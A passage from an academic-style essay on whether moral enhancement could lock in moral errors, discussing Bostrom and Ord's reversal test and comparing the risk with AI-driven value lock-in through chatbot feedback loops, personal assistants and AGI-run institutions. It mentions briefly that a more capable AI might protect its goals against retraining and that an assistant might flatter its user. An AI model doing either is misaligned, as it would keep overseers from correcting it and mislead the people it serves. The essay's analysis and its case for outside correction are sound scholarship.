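| 0.01 | 9.6 | −1.6 |
| 0 | 10 | −2.0 |

An enhancement that makes people less self-critical can be almost permanent in practice, even if they could easily reverse it, because they are less likely to notice that it has led them into moral error. Lowering the chance of noticing from 0.2 to 0.05 is enough to turn a worthwhile programme into a slightly harmful one.

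The chance of noticing a mistake might also fall over time. The first treated generation remembers how people felt before and can compare, but its great-grandchildren will know only what they have read. If the chance starts at 0.2 and halves each generation, the expected value drops from 3.0 to about 0.6. A mistake then has a 65% chance of still being in place after ten generations, compared with 11% if the chance of noticing it stays at 0.2. Any review of a programme should therefore come early, while people who remember life without the treatment are still alive.

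Untreated people could make up for much of the loss. Suppose treated people have a 0.05 chance of noticing a mistake in each generation, and an untreated minority has an independent chance of 0.15. The chance that at least one group notices is then about 0.19, and the expected value rises from −0.2 to about +2.9. But this assumes that the treated majority would act on the minority's warning, and a majority content with its values might not.

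## Whether the lock-in objection rests on status quo bias

People who have never taken an enhancement also judge their dispositions by using those same dispositions. If a treated woman's contentment with her deference is weak evidence that the treatment improved her, then most people's contentment with the ordinary human mixture of sympathy, anger and conformity is weak evidence that the mixture is good. Defenders of enhancement therefore suspect critics of status quo bias, meaning that they prefer this mixture mainly because they are used to it.

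Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, illustrate this bias with a survey of California electricity customers in two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord admit that a single study like this can have other explanations, but think the research as a whole suggests the bias is widespread.

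### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord imagine a safe and affordable way to raise everybody's intelligence. Some critics expect the consequences to be bad overall, for example because cleverer people might get bored sooner or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to *lower* everybody's intelligence. Nearly all of them would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Intelligence could have many levels, and only a few of them can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one. Critics therefore need to explain why it is. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

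Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that a critic could give:

- **Evolutionary adaptation.** Natural selection has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. But a trait that suited prehistoric life may not suit modern life, as a taste for sugar shows. Some improvements also used to cost too much, since larger brains need more food, and others may never have arisen by chance. Most importantly, selection favours leaving descendants, which is different from living well.
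- **Transition costs.** The United States might be better off with metric units but still lose more by switching than it would gain. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would pay the costs of raising intelligence only once, while the benefits would last.
- **Risk.** A change might be unwise if it could do much more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord answer that the unexpected effects could also be good. A tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, could not have foreseen that greater intelligence would lead to music and literature.
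- **Effects on existing persons.** Some philosophers think we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, and have no general reason to create people with better lives. A radical enhancement might even replace a person with somebody else. Bostrom and Ord reply that moderate enhancements would benefit the people who receive them, and that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up, although this changes them profoundly.

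The explanations sometimes succeed. A critic of a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller, for example, could point out that clothes, vehicles and buildings fit people's present heights, and that being taller would bring no obvious benefit.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also describe a case in which a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove the poison, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. It seems clear that people should take it.

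Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. People will slowly recover from the brain damage and, because the therapy is permanent, become more intelligent than anyone was before. They could prevent this by poisoning the water themselves, but that would be absurd. So they must think it good to become more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if no poison had ever entered the water.

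This version separates two things people may mean by the status quo, the present level of a trait and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. It also addresses the four explanations together. Anyone who decides against adding poison has already accounted for the risks and costs of higher intelligence.

### Dispositions that nobody chose

Defenders of moral enhancement can also use the point about natural selection. Critics worry that an enhancer would fix people's dispositions according to mistaken moral views, but evolution has already partly fixed many human dispositions without the guidance of any moral view. Bostrom and Ord note that a capacity for cruelty and cheating might well have helped our ancestors to reproduce. Upbringing then strengthens whichever dispositions parents and teachers happen to approve of. Nobody chose the resulting mixture for its ability to help people discover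 moral errors.

A critic can answer that people with roughly this mixture of dispositions abolished slavery and gave women the vote, so the mixture is compatible with some moral correction. Nobody knows whether the same is true of very different dispositions. Inherited dispositions also vary from person to person and respond to circumstances, and an enhancement might reduce both the variation and the response.

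This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the present mixture of dispositions is the best one for moral progress. People with this mixture took thousands of years to turn against slavery, and people with a slightly different one might have taken half or twice as long.

### Analysis: testing the level of a trait

Bostrom and Ord do not apply their tests to moral lock-in, but the tests suit the lock-in objection well because it is largely about long-term consequences. Suppose a critic says that making people more altruistic would slow moral progress. If she also thinks that making them less altruistic would not speed it up, she has to explain why the present amount of altruism is best for progress. Evolution cannot explain this, since moral progress as we know it is far too recent to have shaped human altruism.

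The critic might say that a trait like agreeableness has to be in balance, since a reform needs people who will object and people who will cooperate. Let $x$ be the proportion of occasions on which a typical citizen goes along with others, and suppose that the speed of moral progress is proportional to

$$x(1-x).$$

Progress is then fastest when $x$ is 0.5. But the argument doesn't show that people are at 0.5 now. If they are at 0.4, a small increase in agreeableness, to 0.5, would speed up progress from 0.24 to 0.25. A large increase, to 0.8, would slow it to 0.16. So the need for balance is a good reason to oppose large changes, but not to oppose all changes. Bostrom and Ord likewise accept that their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum.

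For some traits, the critic can answer yes. Someone who opposes a drug that makes people more deferential may believe that people already defer too much. She does not claim that the present level is best, so she passes the test. However, she then has a reason to favour a treatment that makes people *less* deferential, which would itself be a moral enhancement.

The double reversal test seems to support increasing sympathy. If a pollutant had dulled people's sympathy and they had taken a permanent treatment to restore it, few would want to dull it again once the pollutant had gone.

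But the same test could have misled people in the past. Suppose something in the water had made the wives of an English town less obedient in 1750, and a permanent treatment had restored their obedience. When the water cleared, the treatment would have left them more obedient than ever. Most of the town would probably have seen no reason to prevent this, so the test would have counted in favour of making wives more obedient everywhere. Both tests can expose an attachment to the present amount of a trait, but people who apply them rely on their own moral views to decide whether more or less would be better. The tests therefore don't protect against the errors that the lock-in objection is about.

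### Analysis: testing variation and revisability

A critic may say that she worries about people becoming too alike, not about the average level of any trait. Applying the reversal test to this worry means asking whether moral progress would be faster if people differed more than they do now.

Sparrow (2015), in *Imposing Genetic Diversity*, questions the value of genetic diversity with thought experiments of this kind. He asks people to imagine starting with less diversity than we have and deliberately adding more. A moral version might involve a country where everyone is kind. Hardly anyone would want to make some of its babies cruel for the sake of variety, so few people value moral variation as such. *Valuable and Valueless Diversity*, a reply to Sparrow, argues that a well-developed account of why diversity matters has less troubling implications. The critic could similarly say that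 she values only differences that help people find errors, such as some citizens' willingness to speak up alone.

She then has to say whether there are enough such citizens now. If not, she should want more of them. If there are, she needs to explain how the right number came about. The threshold model gives her little help with this, since a movement can fail because people differ too much as well as too little. She does have a good argument from risk, though. A society whose members have become too different can still try to bring them closer together, but a germline change that every family had received would be much harder to undo.

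The critic's best reply is that her objection concerns people's ability to correct their moral views, not the amount or spread of any trait. She can therefore allow an enhancer to alter many dispositions as long as people keep that ability.

But people's willingness to reconsider their moral views can also increase or decrease, so the test applies to it as well. A critic who thinks less of it would be bad has to say whether more would be good. If she says yes, she passes the test, but her objection becomes a reason to enhance that willingness. If she says no, she has to explain why people are already as willing to reconsider their views as they should be, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that present morality probably contains serious errors.

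The critic might answer that open-minded people can also give up correct views, but she has little reason to oppose a treatment that made people both more open-minded and better at judging arguments. Her position on revisability is therefore close to Schaefer's proposal for indirect enhancement.

The objector can still reject a treatment whose effect on revisability is uncertain, and she need not claim that the present level is best. Suppose a society has a chance $d$ of correcting a particular error in each generation, so that correction takes $1/d$ generations on average. If $d$ is 0.2, the average wait is five generations. Now suppose a treatment is equally likely to raise $d$ to 0.3, which would cut the average wait to 3.3 generations, or to lower it to 0.1, which would lengthen the wait to 10. The expected wait with the treatment is about 6.7 generations, longer than without it, even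 though the expected value of $d$ is unchanged. The treatment would shorten the expected wait only if it had more than a 75% chance of raising $d$ to 0.3.

This is a version of the argument from risk, and the reply about *Australopithecus* does not refute it. Unexpected benefits are possible, but losing some of the ability to revise moral views does more harm than an equal gain would prevent. If $d$ fell to zero, the society would never correct the error.

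Bostrom and Ord apply their test to a related worry, that genetic technology would give parents too much control over later generations. They ask whether it would be better if parents had less influence than they have now. Michael Sandel, a philosopher who thinks parents should be open to whatever children they are given, seems to believe it would, so Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass. C. S. Lewis's fear of one generation's power over the next could also pass, but only for someone willing to reduce the power parents and schools already have.

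### Published criticism of the test

Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that favouring the status quo can be fully rational. He relies on G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, for example, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more, but Job still has reason to regret the children he lost. Nebel suggests that raising or lowering intelligence might similarly damage a way of life that people have reason to keep. He calls this only a partial rescue for critics of raising intelligence, because the benefits could outweigh the loss.

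Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu suspect, according to Nebel, that Cohen's principle is itself an example of status quo bias. Cohen had tried to avoid the charge by pointing out that Bostrom and Ord's tests are about consequences, while his principle is about how to treat valuable things. Nebel agrees with Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu that the principle supports a bias towards the status quo, but denies that the bias is always irrational.

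Cohen's principle does not help the lock-in objection much. It gives people a reason to keep what is valuable in their present way of life, which may include their moral traditions, whereas the lock-in objection is meant to keep those traditions open to change. A critic could combine the two if she wanted to preserve the practice of moral argument itself. Nebel also notes that the status quo sometimes preserves injustice, and the principle gives no reason to protect injustice.

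Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, criticises the test as "economistic ethics". Bostrom and Ord had quoted an earlier article in which he claimed that nobody would benefit if all parents had more intelligent children. Bostrom and Ord restrict their tests to consequences, and accept that the tests cannot fully answer someone who thinks one generation has no right to design the next.

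Another complaint is that the test puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the promoters of a speculative technology should have to show that it works before anyone else has to justify refusing it. The complaint is reasonable for moral enhancement, since no effective treatment exists. But the test only challenges people who claim that changing a trait would make things worse, not people who say they don't know and want evidence first.

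Supporters of new technology can be biased too. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*, argues that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on attitudes to new technology, and perhaps not a prominent one. He calls the influences that make people too optimistic "progress bias" and proposes a test for reducing it. A defender of moral enhancement could also check herself by asking whether she would be impressed by the evidence for oxytocin if it came from trials of an old herbal remedy.

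### Which forms of the objection survive

The lock-in objection fails as a general claim that strengthening approved dispositions slows moral progress. In particular, critics have not explained why the present level of sympathy should be the best one. The objection still holds against treatments that make people more conformist or deferential, because a critic can consistently say that less conformity would be better than the present amount. It also holds against changes that are very large, or that reach everybody and are hard to undo, because the critic can then argue from risk without believing that human nature is already at its best.

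The surviving versions of the lock-in objection are objections to particular treatments, so a critic who relies on them should welcome a safe treatment that made people less deferential or better at recognising a good argument. If she would still reject it, her reason must be something other than lock-in, such as Schaefer's view that people's motives should be their own.

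## How the risk compares with value lock-in through AI

A change that reaches everybody and is hard to undo could also happen without drugs or genetic modification. Some writers fear that artificial intelligence could cause value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and lasts for a very long time, or permanently.

### What writers on AI mean by lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the danger in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, including extinction and permanent dystopias. A tyrant might impose a dystopia by force, or most people might want one because they share a mistake. One of Ord's examples is a world that never recognises some serious injustice and so continues it forever. Critics of moral enhancement fear something very similar.

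In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may later set. He thinks advanced AI could lock in society's values. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes two forms of lock-in. Technology could perpetuate the values of one powerful group, or groups could get stuck in a bad equilibrium despite attempts to leave it. Moral enhancement could lead to the first through a government programme and to the second through parents all choosing the same traits for their children.

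MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which answers the objection that the effects of present actions, apart from those that cause or prevent extinction, will "wash out" over long periods. His summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...?*, lists six developments that could make such effects last. They are institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities), a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the widespread design of new beings, and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways. The last two could both include moral enhancement. MacAskill is not very confident that any of this will happen, but thinks it likely enough to be worth steering.

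### How software could preserve a set of values

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that AI could make values last. Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and successors interpret the founding ideas differently. With AGI, a government could store a detailed record of its values and use AI systems, which never age, to interpret and enforce it. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It argues that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It assumes that the AI's builders can give it the values they intend, and that no rival is strong enough to overthrow the institution.

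Digital copying can preserve the record far more accurately than parents have ever passed their values to their children. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, and the system restores every copy to the majority version at the end of the year. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupt in a given year is about 0.03%. With 21 copies, the chance that most are ever corrupt at once in a billion years is about one in 30 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so a clever attack or a fault in shared software could defeat the system.

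According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel's definition of lock-in requires a single AGI decision-maker at the top of the world order whose values do not change. Moral enhancement alone could not produce such a decision-maker. The same page gives a looser definition, which counts a feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. A germline change that every family received might meet this looser definition.

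Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls this claim about stability one of the weakest points in his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later supplied much of the missing detail, though nobody can test their argument without AGI.

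### A feedback loop between chatbots and their users

Values might also become entrenched gradually, through systems much weaker than AGI. Chatbots learn from what people write, repeat it to other people, and then learn from the people they have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could leave a population confident in false beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps taking her own measurements and also consults the AI, which pools everybody's estimates. She treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly reflects her own earlier estimate, so she counts the evidence behind that estimate twice. The AI then learns from her overconfident estimate and passes it on.

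Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group settles on a false value if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the left side is 4, so the group goes wrong even though its members keep collecting good evidence. With weights of 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and everyone converges on the truth. A large population can stay below the threshold because people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows.

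In this model, any value other than the exact truth is false, so the group could be permanently wrong by only a little. The people in the model can also take measurements. Moral evidence is harder to interpret, which might make people rely on the AI more or trust it less.

Qiu, He and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person had an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised all their opinions. On all four questions, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were copies of one model, were instructed to trust the authority, and received no new evidence from the world. Real people differ more from one another and have other sources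 of information.

The third part of the study used a dataset of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu, He and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion that users mentioned. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

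This is weak evidence of lock-in. Qiu, He and colleagues call it preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks the subjects people raise rather than their opinions. Messages from a thousand users arguing with each other about abortion would look less varied than messages from a thousand users who agreed about everything but wrote about different subjects.

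### Assistants that hold people to their old values

A personal AI assistant could slow moral change without making people more alike. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated 1,000 people, each with an AI assistant. The model represents a person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. The values that work best in the society slowly change, and people adjust to them through experience and by watching their neighbours. But each assistant estimates its user's values from her past behaviour, and its influence pulls her back towards that estimate.

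Suppose the best values change at a steady rate. Let $w$ be the speed at which a person learns from experience, $\lambda$ the speed at which the assistant updates its picture of her, and $\alpha$ the strength of its pull. Leaving her neighbours out, her values lag behind the best ones by

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

steps. At the default settings, where $w$ is 0.05 and both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. Sudden changes caused more trouble. After an extreme shock, people with weakly pulling assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly pulling ones stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants, because the assistants still agreed with them.

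The delay can spread to institutions. In one version of the model, the society's norms partly follow the average citizen, so people who change slowly hold back the norms they are trying to catch up with. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to citizens as fast as citizens learn from experience, norms change at half the speed of the outside pressure when assistants have no pull, a third at the default pull, and a seventh with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

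These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing people. They also concern how well people fit their society, not whether they are right. An abolitionist in a slave port would count as badly adapted, and if a democracy turned fascist, an assistant that held citizens to their old values would count as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resistance is sometimes a moral duty. Their model is therefore better evidence about the speed of moral change than about its direction.

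The two studies describe different dangers, and each has a counterpart in moral enhancement. An assistant that pulls its user towards her old values resembles a treatment that makes a disposition less responsive to circumstances, while a chatbot that draws everybody towards the same opinions resembles one that narrows moral variation. Tomašev and colleagues found that values set by a developer could also narrow variation, because they pull all users towards one point even when people influence each other very little.

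### Training AI for moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build AI that would keep up with moral progress. They trained 18 language models on 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, with a smaller and a larger model for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These models stood in for the people of each period. Other AI systems then had to follow values as they changed from century to century, predict later values, or interact with the simulated people without holding back their progress.

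The researchers compared retraining an AI on each century's values with methods that extended past trends into the future. Neither approach was consistently better, and the researchers describe their results as exploratory. The documents were almost all in English, and the historical models only partly reflected real changes in values.

A more basic problem is that the prediction test rewards an AI for being close to the values of later centuries, whether or not they are better. This works if later values are usually better, but opinion can move in the wrong direction for decades. An AI that extended the trend in Swedish opinion in 1935 would probably have endorsed more sterilisation.

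*ProgressGym*'s project lead, Tianyi Qiu, later co-wrote *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which looks for signs of lock-in and leaves remedies largely to future research. Other researchers have studied whether AI can recognise a change in moral views. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session.

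When participants were given the same comparison again, they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. AI models that learned from a participant's choices predicted that person's choices less accurately if the participant was inconsistent. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one, depending on the type of model.

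Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them, or perhaps because they were tired. An AI should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that it can't distinguish them from choices alone. Their participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over a few days, which is a very short time for a moral view to change. The study therefore shows how much noise an AI would have to filter out, but provides little evidence about real moral change.

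### The two risks side by side

| | Moral enhancement | Value lock-in through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | People respond differently to the same drug, and children inherit a random half of each parent's genes | Developers can copy a model exactly and check the copies for errors |
| Replacement of generations | Treated people die, and their children start afresh unless the change is heritable or every generation receives it | Software does not age, though developers now replace models often |
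| Speed | Weeks for an effective drug, generations for a germline programme | A new model can reach all its users within days |
| Uptake | No programme exists | More than a billion people use AI systems every month |
| Resistance to change | Enhanced people may not want to change back | Developers can retrain present systems, but a more capable AI might protect its goals |
| Ease of reversal | Easy for a drug, very hard for a universal germline change | Easy for a chatbot, perhaps impossible once AI controls a government's means of force |

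AI is the more serious risk in most of these respects. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the uptake figure and also reports that Google's AI search summaries reach more than two billion people a month. An AI-run institution could also last far longer than any treatment, and it could enforce a moral error on people who had recognised it as an error.

AI's speed leaves less time to notice a mistake. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that print changed public opinion over generations and left a partly visible record, while chatbots can influence people within months, mostly in private conversations. But people can use a chatbot without letting it decide for them. They found that most studies measure what people say they do or would be willing to do, so nobody knows how often people act on an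 AI's advice without checking it. They also think that varied models, or users who distrust AI, could prevent opinions from converging.

Moral enhancement is the more serious risk when it damages people's ability to recognise an error. Suppose an AI-run government enforced the English marriage customs of 1750. A wife could still think it unjust that she had to obey her husband, and might tell her daughter so, even if neither could change the law. If a germline programme had instead made all women obedient by nature, people could be completely free to change the law and hardly anyone would want to.

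AI can also change what people think, so this contrast is only partial. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested shifted people's moral ratings in five minutes. But people can stop using a chatbot or read other things, and their children will not inherit its influence.

Each risk could also make the other worse. An AI-run government could overcome low uptake by forcing a whole population to accept a treatment. Citizens made more deferential by the treatment would be less likely to question the government's AI.

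### Fixed values, revisable values and outside correction

One way to deal with AI is to give it good values and make them as hard as possible to change. A fixed rule against helping to build biological weapons, for example, protects people even if someone makes a clever argument against it or a later government has worse morals. But this approach has the same weakness as direct moral enhancement, because any errors in the values become fixed too. A few narrow prohibitions are therefore much safer to fix than a complete moral outlook. Similarly, MacAskill says that people may have to lock in some institutions to keep their values in general from being locked in.

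Another approach is to let an AI's values change as people's values do. Tomašev and colleagues propose "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant influences its user less and updates its model of her faster when her values lag behind her society's. In their simulation, this freed people from their outdated values. However, the method requires knowing how far the user's values are from the best ones. The simulation supplies this distance, but nobody knows it in a society that shares a moral error.

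The two mathematical models also suggest that an AI that learns more from its users can help or harm them. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that learns faster from its user holds her back less. In the model by Qiu, He and colleagues, an AI that gives more weight to its users' beliefs brings the group closer to lock-in, because those beliefs already reflect what the AI told them. Assistants that each learned from only one user might avoid some of this feedback. With a single user, the condition for lock-in becomes $\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$, so the user, the assistant or both would have to give the other's beliefs more weight than their own. An assistant that flattered its user and seemed wiser than her might still meet this condition.

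Outside correction means someone other than the AI can examine its values and retrain or replace it. The AI does not have to recognise its own mistakes, but the people who correct it may share them.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines all three approaches. It sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and leaves most other questions to the model's judgement. Anthropic acknowledges in it that parts may later look deeply wrong, and intends to revise it. The company also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own moral reasoning, because training might have given it bad values that nobody has noticed.

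These provisions make it easier to correct errors that Anthropic recognises, but Anthropic decides what to revise. An error that the company shared with most of its critics could survive every revision. Such an error could also survive a policy of supporting only enhancements that are acceptable under every reasonable outlook. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend having many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. That would help where different institutions or communities make different mistakes, and it would limit the power of any single developer.

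Correcting moral errors from outside is much harder to justify with enhanced people than with AI. A company can retrain a chatbot without asking it, and few people now object. A government that wanted to remove a mistaken enhancement from adults who were content with it would have to persuade them or violate their right to refuse.
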